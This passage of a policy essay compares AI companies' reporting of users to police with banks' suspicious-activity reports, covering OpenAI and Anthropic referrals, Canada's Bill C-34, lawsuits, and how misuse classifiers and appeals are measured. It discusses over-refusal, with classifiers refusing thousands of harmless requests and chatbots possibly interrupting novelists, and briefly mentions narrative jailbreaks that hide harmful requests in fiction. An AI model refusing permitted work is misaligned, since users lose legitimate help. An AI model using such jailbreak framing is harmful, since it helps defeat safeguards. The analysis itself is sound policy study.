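Rijo lists what OpenAI left out, including the countries involved, the number of arrests, the totals for earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Without knowing how many cases were reviewed and how they turned out, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals reflect very good or very poor judgment. The table shows two invented companies that each made 200 referrals.

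| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed by staff | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Users referred to the police | 200 | 200 |
| Dangerous users among those referred | 120 | 10 |
| Dangerous users reviewed but not referred | 5 | 150 |

At Company A, 60% of referrals to the police are correct, and staff miss few of the dangerous users they review. At Company B, 5% of referrals are correct, and staff miss most of the dangerous users they review. A reader who saw only the number of referrals could not tell the companies apart.

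### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic also reports some users. A Florida woman allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, *'You are never truly anonymous'*, 2026). Anthropic reported the conversation, and deputies arrested her at home. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026).

Anthropic's human reviewers had flagged a Florida woman's chat with Claude, and she later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). At least three such conversations had reached the police since August, according to the headline of the article the post links to, from the technology publication Tom's Hardware.

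The San Francisco Focal, a small local news site, described a less clear-cut group of cases in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). The article cites records of at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed that year about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats came from Claude chats. The company gave the police users' identifying information even when its own security staff doubted that a threat was credible.

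If that account is right, Anthropic reported some weak suspicions. But the threats were against its own employees, so it had a reason that a bank filing defensively lacks. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how readily it would report a user who threatened a stranger.

### Bill C-34 in Canada

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on June 10, 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

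This trigger is broader than OpenAI's standard because the danger need not be imminent. It is closer to the American rule that banks must report when they have "reason to suspect" a crime, but the trigger covers only serious violence.

A company that broke the act or its regulations could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. Ignoring the guidelines would not by itself break the act, because they are not regulations. But the bill also allows binding regulations on what chatbot companies must do when users express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. These could perhaps include a duty to call the police, which would make the recommendation an obligation.

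Companies would not be liable for violating the act if they had exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. This defense would not cover claims by users whom they wrongly reported. American banks do have protection from lawsuits by the people they report.

In October the justice minister tabled a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

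### The lawsuits in the United States

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have put this question before a federal court in California. Victims, their families and others had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman when Global News published *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

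On December 7 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn under the Tarasoff rule. If the court disagreed, the penalty for failing to warn would be damages, and judges would decide case by case what triggers the duty. They would also have to decide how to treat a company that reported someone in good faith but was wrong.

### The case for a legal duty

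British Columbia says it has had to pay for a new school, mental-health care and other consequences of the shooting. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for failing to, would make a company take some of these costs into account when it sets its reporting threshold.

Legislators could also set one public standard for every company. Geist recounts that Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to find out how they made these decisions. Lior thinks a duty would encourage companies to adopt clearer rules about when to act on a flagged account.

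An AI company's other measures also have limits. Van Rootselaar got around her ban by opening another account, and refusing a request does not stop a person who already has a gun. Only someone outside the company can visit the user, speak to the family or remove weapons from the house.

Lior calls the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because automated systems had flagged the content and people had reviewed it. Her narrow version of the duty, limited to such cases, would apply to what a company already knew and would not require it to start reading everyone's conversations.

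### The case against a legal duty

Opponents of a duty to report users to the police expect it to produce too many reports. In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a company's staff review 10,000 worrying accounts a year, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone unless the police step in. Under a strict standard, the company refers 20 users, including five of the ten, while under a looser one it refers 2,000, including nine.

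The looser standard leads to reports on four more dangerous people and 1,976 more harmless ones each year. If each check takes five hours, the extra reports require 9,900 hours of police work, or five or six full-time officers. Most people would accept that if the police could prevent all four attacks. If the police could prevent only one in ten, the looser standard would stop one attack every two and a half years, and the police would check nearly 5,000 harmless people in that time. Some people would still think that worthwhile. Whether the looser standard is justified depends heavily on what the police can do with a report, which is also unresolved in the Tumbler Ridge case.

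Diab adds that the police already struggle with growing amounts of digital evidence, and that companies would have to keep scanning private conversations to find threats. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could encourage surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

Companies might respond by monitoring less, since they can't report what they haven't seen. Bill C-34 leaves some room for this because it would not require them to search for harmful content. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, but a company could reduce its monitoring gradually and cite users' privacy as the reason.

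Dangerous users might also move to services that monitor them less closely. OpenAI told the court that Van Rootselaar complained about ChatGPT's newer updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. She was reacting to ChatGPT's answers rather than to a reporting rule, but she evidently thought she had alternatives.

Geist would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it. That would reduce the pressure to report every doubtful case, because a company could defend a careful decision that turned out badly. This approach would work only if outsiders could see the process, so he wants companies to publish their standards.

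### An expert body between companies and the police

Some commentators propose that a "digital safety commission" of trained threat assessors sort AI companies' reports before the police see them, as the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC) sorts reports from banks.

Under Bill C-34, the Digital Safety Commission would write the guidelines, but companies would send their reports straight to the RCMP.

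Diab objects that such a body would have only fragments of conversation to judge from, which is true if it sees only what the company sent. A body that could also check police and firearms records would know much more than either the company or an officer who received an isolated referral.

Suppose a conversation suggests a 1% chance that the user is dangerous, and that half of dangerous users, but only 1% of harmless ones, have both guns at home and a history of police calls about their behavior. If the records show both, the chance that the user is dangerous rises to about 34%. Otherwise, it falls to about 0.5%. The assessors could then forward the first case and close the second without sending anyone to the user's home.

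These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the records are independent of what made the conversation look suspicious. The method would also bring extra scrutiny to people the police had visited during a mental-health crisis, most of whom would be harmless. A person with no record could still be dangerous, and half the dangerous users in this example have no record.

American banks usually have 30 days to report suspicious activity, but a threat to attack a school tomorrow needs a response within hours. Companies could send urgent threats straight to the police and the rest to the expert body. Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 would probably have gone to the expert body, since OpenAI had judged the risk not to be imminent.

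The body would also need rules about what companies send and how long it keeps the material. The complaint by the Brazilian farmer's lawyer suggests that reports should include the chatbot's replies, because a violent message may read differently if the chatbot suggested the idea. Bill C-34 would require social media companies to keep certain violent content for a year after removing it and then, in most cases, destroy it. A similar limit would matter for the body because most people in its files would probably be innocent.

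An expert body would reduce the harm done by each mistaken report, which justifies a lower threshold for reporting. But it might also make companies less careful, because a company that could pass every doubtful case to the body would have less reason to decide any of them itself. In Takáts's model, cheaper reports similarly encourage banks to report everything. The body might then be unable to handle the volume if, for example, it was able to review 200 reports a quarter easily but received 20,000.

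### Whether AI companies face one-sided penalties

OpenAI is being sued in California for failing to report a user, and the case has brought it months of bad publicity. This puts pressure on OpenAI to report users, but it is weaker and less certain than the pressure banks face. American banks have a clear legal duty to report suspicious activity, and regulators examine them and have a long record of imposing large fines. The California court has not yet decided whether OpenAI had any duty to warn.

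AI companies also have commercial reasons not to report users. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank, and may leave a company they expect to report them. Bank customers usually don't find out that a SAR was filed about them, whereas the Florida case became national technology news within days.

OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling was about court records, not reports to the police, but if other judges agree, AI companies will have one less legal reason not to report users in doubtful cases.

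*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article reposted by a civil liberties group, argues that the Canadian bill's unclear duties and large penalties would give AI companies "every incentive to avoid non-compliance". As it stands, the bill gives companies a stronger incentive to interrupt conversations than to call the police. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A company that failed to build this in could be fined.

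Under the bill, social media companies need not adopt measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. The corresponding chatbot sections have no such clause, although the commission must consider freedom of expression and privacy when it writes regulations. A company would risk a penalty only for interrupting users too rarely, so it might set its chatbot to interrupt novelists and angry teenagers as well.

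### How to recognize defensive reporting

The clearest warning sign would be referrals rising while the share that police find useful falls. The table compares two ways a company's referrals could triple.

| | Referrals | Useful referrals | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| More dangerous users, same standard | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Weaker suspicions reported | 600 | 90 | 15% |

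In the last row, only ten of the 400 extra referrals (2.5%) were useful, so the 15% average overstates how useful they were.

Even this pattern would not prove that fear of penalties was the cause. A company might lower its threshold because it had decided that a missed attack was worse than many wasted police visits. To tell the difference, investigators could read what reviewers wrote before each referral. The reporting would be defensive if reviewers increasingly recorded that a user was probably harmless and the company reported the user anyway, citing its legal exposure. Researchers could also compare companies that had been sued with similar ones that had not, as Gara and colleagues compared inspected and uninspected banks in Italy.

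The police would need to apply one definition of a "useful" report consistently, such as one that led them to find a weapon or a plan, or to get help for someone in a crisis. Arrests alone would be a poor measure, because an officer might prevent an attack by persuading a family to lock up its guns. The share of useful reports could also fall only because the police had too few people to follow up.

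OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, Rijo notes, and it will choose which findings to share. The period covered by the first report also begins after both the shooting and the change in criteria, so OpenAI would have to publish figures going back to at least early 2025 to show whether either affected the quality of its referrals.

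## Whether monitors find out if they were right

An AI company cannot publish the share of its referrals that proved useful unless the police tell it what happened. Banks have filed SARs for decades and seldom learn whether they were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found in 2019 that FinCEN and law enforcement agencies gave some institutions feedback on the usefulness of their reports, but not regularly or broadly. A review of the research, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), notes that banks get little feedback. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, investigators asked banks for more information about a median of only 4% of SARs.

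The main reason is that FinCEN has little to pass on. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), the agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affected a case. Congress had told the Department of Justice to report every year how often the filings contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics, and the department said their data systems made it hard to connect a filing with the outcome of a case. GAO has since recorded that the department carried out both of its recommendations. The department's next report contained more statistics, but GAO says only that the department "may" be able to provide further ones.

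Even with good records, it would be hard to tell which filings helped a case, because one case can draw on hundreds. In 2025 agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards. Investigators had reviewed 16,172 filings in those cases, an average of about 437 per case, and many of the filings probably added nothing.

Some banks now get more information from government agencies. In March 2025 the criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, announced a program called CI-FIRST to give financial institutions "actionable feedback" on the reports they file. FinCEN also holds meetings where agencies and banks share information about particular crimes, such as fentanyl trafficking. These meetings can teach a bank what to look for, but the bank may not learn whether its own reports were right.

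### The examiner's findings

Examiners give banks regular feedback, but in Baer's account it is almost entirely about SARs that a bank failed to file. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank missed a launderer who deposited $6,800 in cash at a time, just below its $7,000 alert threshold. The bank lowers the threshold to $6,000. Alerts rise by half, and analysts report the doubtful ones because the examiner will return. No investigator tells the bank that the extra reports were useless, so it has no evidence for raising the threshold again. At the next examination, the examiner finds a launderer who deposited $5,800 at a time, which gives the bank a reason to lower the threshold further.

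An examiner who looks only for missed cases can find some even at the best possible threshold. In the earlier cost example, a case was worth acting on if it had at least a 0.1% chance of being misuse, because a miss cost 999 times as much as a false alarm. Suppose a million deposits fall below that threshold and have an average 0.02% chance of being laundering, so that about 200 of them are. Reviewing all of them would cost 1,000,000 units and prevent at most 199,800 units of harm. The bank is therefore right to leave them alone, even though an examiner could later point to about 200 missed cases.

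A lower threshold at one bank can then become the standard for others. Penalty orders are public, most banks buy their rules from the same few vendors, and an examiner who has seen one bank use $6,000 may ask the next why it uses $7,000. The spread of thresholds between banks is an inference from how the industry works, not a measured effect.

The bankers who describe this pressure also want lighter supervision. The pressure doesn't always work, since U.S. Bank and TD Bank limited their alerts for years to save money. In Italy, inspections led banks to file more high-risk reports as well as more weak ones, so a bank that files more reports in response to examiners may be correcting a real failure.

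AI companies have no such examiners, but publicity could affect them in a similar way. The public learns about a missed warning when an attacker turns out to have used a chatbot, but rarely hears about a needless police visit to a harmless user.

### Searches, related filings and new cases

The agencies publish figures on their use of bank reports, but a search, a filing about a suspect and a case that began with a filing are very different measures of use. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) allows a comparison within one agency.

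| IRS criminal investigations, fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Staff searched the bank filings | 94.0% |
| At least one filing concerned the main subject | 88.6% |
| At least one SAR concerned the main subject | 79.7% |
| The case began with a filing of any kind | 11.7% |
| The case began with a SAR | about 10.4% |

The last row follows from the one above it, because 89.3% of the cases that began with a filing began with a SAR.

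A search shows only that a person or a program looked in the data. Of the 63.9 million searches that FinCEN counted in fiscal 2025, users made 2.52 million with FinCEN's own search tool. The other 96% came from federal agencies that have the data built into their systems. The FBI's software matches filings to suspects automatically, so a single suspect could account for many searches that no agent made by hand. The total depends partly on how agencies design their software.

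A related filing shows that the government had information about the suspect, but not that the information came before the investigation or made a difference to it. A bank may file a SAR because it has heard about an arrest, for example. Two-thirds of the IRS cases had a cash report on the main subject, but these reports are common. Institutions filed 21.5 million of them that year, and an honest restaurant owner would have some too. To judge the 88.6% figure, the IRS would have to compare its suspects with similar people it was not investigating. Its 98% conviction rate in cases with filings also means little without the rate in cases that had none.

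Cases that began with a filing are the best evidence that suspicious activity reports (SARs) reveal crimes nobody knew about. The number of these cases understates the reports' value, because a SAR can also expose an accomplice or a hidden account in a case that is already open. Teams of investigators in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to look for leads in SARs and other filings, and the IRS says these teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years.

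FinCEN's figures on the FBI are the closest thing to a count of how many SARs an agency finds useful. In fiscal 2025, people under investigation in five FBI programs, including terrorism, public corruption and complex financial crime, appeared in about 20,000 SARs, roughly 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed that year. The true share that helped someone is probably higher, because the count leaves out other FBI programs, other agencies and any use in later years. But a SAR can mention someone under investigation without having helped to catch them, so the count may also include SARs that didn't help.

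### What 90% of users said

FinCEN also asks investigators whether the data help. About 1,400 users of its search tool completed a survey in fiscal 2025. Among them, 91% of those who query the data called the results valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination.

FinCEN warns that fewer than 80% of the people it asked replied, and that it did not check whether they differed from those who didn't. If only half replied, and everyone else found the data useless, the true share who found it useful would be about 46%. The survey also covered only users of the search tool, which accounts for 4% of searches.

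Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, made a more basic objection in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026). He complained that FinCEN presented the result under the heading "Effectiveness +90%", although it shows only that law enforcement officials value the data. They would value almost any extra information they got for free. The survey leaves out what banks spend on the reports and what happens to customers who lose their accounts. He also recalled a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI had found the data a good source for a suspect's verified name and address.

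This objection is sound, but his numbers have problems. He attributes 11.7% of IRS cases to SARs, but that figure covers all bank filings. The 275 investigations in his title come from one agency and rest on an estimate of its caseload, while the 28.7 million reports include millions of cash reports that banks must file whether or not they suspect anything. He also sees a conflict between the 86% who said they had opened a case with the data and the 11.7% of IRS cases that began that way, but both can be true. If ten investigators each opened ten cases, one of them from a SAR, all ten could say they had opened a case with the data, although only 10% of the cases began with a SAR.

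Anthony concludes that if the records mainly help after the police have noticed a crime, the police should get a warrant for them. Investigators may not know which bank to ask, but FinCEN can already ask thousands of institutions at once for them whether they hold accounts for someone suspected of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive responses. That program doesn't cover other crimes, and it can't reveal a suspect whom nobody has noticed.

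### The missing labels

Banks know even less about the customers they never flagged. A machine-learning model is trained on labeled cases, and a bank has labels only for cases that somebody chose to review. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have come back for trial or committed a crime. Past records are therefore not enough to fully test a new system for predicting who is safe to release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) says medicine has long had the same problem, because doctors often give the definitive test for a disease only to patients who already look ill.

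Banks often get no confirmation of whether their suspicions were right, even about the customers they reported, whereas courts eventually learn whether the defendants they released came back to court.

Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, trained models to flag suspected money laundering in claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. Criminals may launder money by insuring stolen goods and claiming for damage to them. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation and treats them as legitimate. The data included about 2.5 million such claims and 148 in which Fremtind had refused to pay and reported the customer for suspected laundering. The best model placed nearly two-thirds of the reported cases among the 2% to 6% of claims it ranked as most suspicious.

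That result measures how well the model predicted the insurer's decisions. Public court records showed no prosecution for money laundering in any of the 148 cases. Some of the 2.5 million "legitimate" claims may also have been laundering, and flagging those would have counted as errors. The researchers acknowledge these limits. They also worried that the model would learn when the insurer was investigating more, perhaps because it had hired staff or come under pressure from regulators, so they adjusted their data to reduce that risk.

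A hypothetical bank shows how misleading the measured results can be. It has 100,000 customers, 1,000 of whom launder money. Its rules for detecting unusual cash deposits flagged 1,000 customers, and analysts correctly reported the 300 launderers among them. The other 700 launderers use checks, so nobody reviewed them and the bank's records list them as honest. The bank now tests two models that each flag 1,000 customers.

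| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Known launderers flagged (of 300) | 270 | 240 |
| Unknown launderers flagged (of 700) | 35 | 350 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 80% |
| True recall | 30.5% | 59% |
| Measured precision | 27% | 24% |
| True precision | 30.5% | 59% |

Model B catches almost twice as many launderers as Model A, but the bank counts Model B's 350 discoveries as false alarms. Model A therefore looks better on both measures, and the bank would probably buy it.

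The example assumes that every past report was correct. If the bank also reported 200 innocent restaurants after an examiner criticized it for missing a guilty one, a model trained on those reports would learn to treat restaurants as suspicious. It would flag more of them, analysts who remembered the examiner would report some, and those reports would go into the next round of training. The defensive filing would then continue even if the examiner had moved on. *AMLgentex*, a paper by Swedish researchers and bankers (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), describes a milder version of the problem, in which SARs are unreliable labels because they often contain unverified or subjective suspicions.

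Some researchers built a simulator that produces artificial transactions and records which ones are laundering, so they can measure exactly what a detector missed. In another simulation, *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and those designed to evade detection received one about half as often as standard criminal payments. Ranking detectors by those labels would favor the ones that catch unsophisticated criminals. But simulated launderers behave as their designers imagined, and real ones may be harder to tell from honest customers.

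### What AI companies don't see

AI companies also use invented cases, such as the training examples that language models wrote for Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic enforces its usage policy with Claude models prompted or trained to detect particular violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A prompted model can work from a description of the violation instead of a record of past bans.

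This avoids copying old habits, but the examples still contain only the kinds of misuse somebody thought of. Red-teaming adds methods the rule writers missed, but only those that paid testers try. If a company took both its training and test examples from these sources, its measured recall could be high for the same reason as Model A's. Using one language model to write examples and a similar one to grade the results could make this worse, since both may miss the same kinds of misuse.

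A ban, like jail, also prevents anyone from seeing what the person would have done otherwise. Once an AI company has banned someone for asking about toxins, it can't see whether their next 20 questions would have been about a chemistry exam or a subway station. If the person opens another account, as Van Rootselaar did, the company has to recognize them before it can learn anything. Letting a suspect continue under close watch would provide more evidence, and the police sometimes ask banks to keep accounts open for this reason. But few people would want a company to do this with someone who might be building a weapon.

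Companies do check some of their decisions. OpenAI wrote in its *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024 in the European Union, that people periodically review samples of its automated systems' output and that internal experts regularly review its human moderators' work. As a sign of accuracy, it cited a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test. That figure measures progress on a fixed set of examples, not how many real users OpenAI wrongly warned or banned.

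### What appeals reveal

A banned user who appeals gives the company information it would not otherwise have. Anthropic publishes the totals. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with two later editions and adds the percentages.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
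| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Users appealed about the same share of bans throughout, but in the first half of 2026 their appeals succeeded about three times as often as in the previous six months. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully when it banned eight times as many, or made one large mistake and reversed it, or become more willing to believe users. We can't tell which from the totals, which also combine bans for dangerous misuse with bans for every other reason. A breakdown by reason would be much better evidence about the misuse classifiers.

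Platforms in the European Union reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, they have overturned 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. The gap doesn't prove that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes, because most of those decisions were about posts and accounts on other kinds of services, and because Anthropic may be harder to persuade.

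People who appeal aren't a random sample either. Innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, but they may not bother if opening another account is easier. A fraud ring may appeal every ban in the hope that a few appeals succeed. Whoever reviews the appeal can also be wrong. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had shut down accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had caused some incorrect deactivations.

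Appeals can't reveal missed misuse, because people only appeal decisions that go against them. They also reveal little about refusals unless users know that a safeguard was responsible. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). OpenAI makes a weaker commitment about bans and other penalties, saying it "may" notify users and give its reasons (OpenAI, 2026, *Transparency & content moderation*).

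### Reports that customers can't see

Bank customers can't appeal a SAR, because the bank isn't allowed to reveal that one exists. The government has good reasons for this secrecy. A suspect who knew about the report could destroy evidence, move the money, or threaten the employee who wrote it. Banks might also report less if their customers could find out.

Many banks were so cautious about this rule that they asked what they could safely tell customers about suspected fraud. Regulators answered on September 2, 2026, in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. The secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the facts behind it. A bank can discuss a transaction's date, amount and parties, ask for documents, or tell a customer that it is restricting or closing an account because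 of suspected fraud. It can do so even if a well-informed customer might guess that a SAR exists.

This gives customers a chance to correct a mistake early, but the statement only allows such conversations. It doesn't require them or give customers a right to an explanation. Once the bank has filed a report, the customer can't ask it to make a correction, because the bank isn't allowed to confirm that the report exists. The report stays in the government's database, and the bank's own record of it may be used as an example of suspicious behavior for the next model.

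One of Fremtind's cases shows how an investigation can miss evidence when the customer knows only part of the suspicion. A customer claimed about $90,000 for stolen goods. Fremtind suspected a faked burglary and asked about the missing receipts. The customer said many of the items were gifts but wouldn't let the insurer contact the people who gave them. The insurer rejected the claim and then, without telling the customer, investigated whether the goods had been bought with criminal or undeclared income. Tax and debt records suggested that the household couldn't have afforded them. Bank statements might have settled the question, but the investigator decided they weren't necessary. The customer could have offered them if they had known about the second suspicion.

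AI companies have more freedom than banks to explain their decisions. They could tell a user which policy a request appeared to break but withhold the score and the exact wording that triggered the classifier, since those details would help an attacker more than an honest user. A referral to the police is closer to a bank's suspicious activity report (SAR), because a warning could prompt someone to hide a gun or act sooner. Users can't contest a referral they don't know about, so an outsider would have to look for mistakes in those cases.

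### Reviewing people whom nothing flagged

The most direct way to find missed cases is to review a random sample of everyone the system passed. In the example above, the bank's old rules left 99,000 customers unflagged, including 700 launderers. If investigators examined 2,000 of the 99,000 at random and recognized every launderer, they would expect to find about 14. Each launderer found would represent 49.5 customers, so the bank would estimate that it had missed 693 launderers. Allowing for chance, the true number could be from about 380 to 1,160, which would put the old rules' recall between 21% and 44%.

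That is a wide range, but it would stop the bank from believing that it had caught nearly everyone. The sample would also help the bank choose between the two models, because Model A would flag about one of the 14 launderers and Model B about seven.

Such a sample can find the launderers who use checks, whom tests just below a threshold would miss, but investigators would spend most of their time on honest people's accounts. At an AI company, they would read private conversations. The company could limit the intrusion by having an AI model read the sample first, but people would still have to check some of the conversations the model cleared. When misuse is very rare, the company would also need a far larger sample or the stratified sampling described earlier.

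### Finding out what happened to a report

Investigators could tell banks much more without tracking all 4.8 million SARs. FinCEN could pick 1,000 at random each year and, three years later, ask the agencies what happened to those reports. If 10% had helped a case, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points of the true share. The answers should distinguish reports that led investigators to a crime, reports on people whom investigators cleared, and reports that nobody opened.

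This would still take years, and agencies might call reports useful too readily, especially if they wanted banks to keep filing. They might also have to withhold answers about open cases. AI companies have an easier task for now. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, so it and the police could follow up every one.

### Second reviewers and outside auditors

A blind second review shows how much a decision depends on who made it. Two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answer or the classifier's score. Suppose two reviewers examine the same 1,000 flagged exchanges and each confirms 50 as misuse, but only 30 exchanges are on both lists. They agree on 960 of the 1,000, but on only 30 (43%) of the 70 that at least one of them called misuse. If a ban depends on one reviewer's opinion, many users keep or lose their accounts because of who reviewed their case.

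The company can also mix in some unflagged exchanges without telling reviewers which they are. Reviewers who know that a classifier flagged everything they read may start to see misuse everywhere, or to dismiss it all. But blind review can't prove that an answer is right. If neither reviewer knows enough chemistry to recognize a dangerous question, both will give the same wrong answer.

A company can also stop its internal checks, as U.S. Bank did with its below-threshold tests, but an outside auditor can insist on them. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in that category. OpenAI had four months to comply. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI must now prepare for an independent audit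 at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data for some studies of the risks.

An audit won't necessarily measure a classifier's errors. Banks already have to arrange independent testing of their monitoring programs, but an auditor can confirm that staff followed the written procedures without learning whether they caught anyone. To measure errors, the auditor would have to choose the cases, including some the company never flagged, and have qualified people judge them again from scratch.

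## Where AI misuse differs from money laundering

A bank knows how much money a customer moved, when, and to whom, but it usually has to guess why. An AI company has the user's words, which often give a reason, though it may not be the real one. This and several other differences affect which lessons from banking apply to AI.

### What banks and AI companies can see

Ordinary money launderers hide where money came from, so a bank can look for income that a customer's job doesn't explain. But Takáts points out that terrorist financing mostly uses legal money, such as charitable donations, for an illegal purpose. A bank could trace every dollar to a legal source and still miss the crime, which depends on what the recipient plans to do.

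By contrast, a request for instructions to make a nerve agent contains most of what an AI company needs to decide whether to answer, whoever is asking. For harms like this, missing facts are less of a problem than they are for banks, and a model that understands requests better should make fewer mistakes.

A misuse detector has to understand the words. In tests from early 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that some specialized products reacted mainly to the form of a request. They flagged questions written in the style of a known jailbreak, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed a plain question about making a bomb. A bank rule that considers only the size and timing of deposits has the same weakness. General-purpose language models did better when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, and a vote among three of them raised the best detection rate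 from 90% to 94% on a small set of prompts. Models have improved a lot since then.

Even a classifier that understood every word a user wrote couldn't learn everything about the user's intentions. Suppose 100,000 users write a realistic scene of a school shooting, and ten of them are planning one. If those ten write much the same things as the others, such as novelists and gamers, the classifier would be wrong about 9,999 of every 10,000 users it flagged. The lesson about missing facts therefore applies fully to threats of violence. A bank may be better able than an AI company to check an explanation. An analyst who is told that $9,200 came from the sale of a car can ask for the bill of sale, but a user who says "it's for my novel" seldom has proof.

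Attackers also hide harmful requests inside stories, and the benchmark included these "narrative" jailbreaks. A company that allowed anything described as fiction would answer them, but flagging all violent fiction would interrupt thousands of writers. A company can avoid part of this problem by considering what an answer would let someone do. For example, its model could help write a thriller character who makes a poison without giving a working recipe.

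### Refusing an answer and filing a report

A SAR usually helps an investigation later, but banks and governments can sometimes stop money in time to recover it. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which works with foreign governments to recover money from online fraud. Its partners froze $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million of that. These cases start with a reported theft, so the evidence is much stronger than in a typical SAR.

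An AI classifier can stop an answer before any harm occurs, and on far weaker evidence than a report to the police would need. In the earlier example of ten million exchanges, the better classifier refused about 5,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones. Users would lose time and perhaps some important work to the wrong refusals, but the police would have no extra reports to read. If the company sent all 5,090 cases to the police, officers would have to search for the 90 harmful ones.

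Takáts's "crying wolf" argument is about investigators who can't tell which reports matter, so it barely applies to automatic refusals. It applies fully to referrals, and it also applies inside the company if human reviewers have to read every refused exchange.

Refusals also change the incentives, because a refused user notices at once and can switch to a competitor. This gives an AI company a commercial reason not to refuse too much, which weakens the lesson that penalties for missed cases push monitors toward false alarms. But losing a few toxicologists would hardly affect the company's business, and fear of losing customers could make it too permissive.

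Companies can respond to suspected misuse with something milder than a refusal. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools and support* announced messages that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help. Such a message harms an innocent user much less than a ban, so the threshold rule allows a company to show it on weaker evidence.

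### A steady flow and a single catastrophe

Takáts cites a 2001 FBI estimate that criminals launder between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion worldwide. Stephen Saccoccia alone laundered up to $550 million for the Cali and Medellín drug cartels. The terrorists behind the September 11 attacks transferred about $500,000, less than a thousandth as much. Stopping nine-tenths of drug money might prevent much of the harm it does, but banks that stopped nine-tenths of transfers to terrorists could still miss the one that funds an attack that kills many people.

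AI misuse also includes both kinds of harm. Scams and phishing emails do damage every day, while people fear AI-assisted biological weapons mainly because a single attack could kill so many. A company can learn about scams by watching whether losses rise or fall, but it can't rely on a record of biological catastrophes to adjust a classifier, which makes the banks' lack of feedback an even more serious warning for AI. Companies have to learn from failed attempts, tests and near misses instead.

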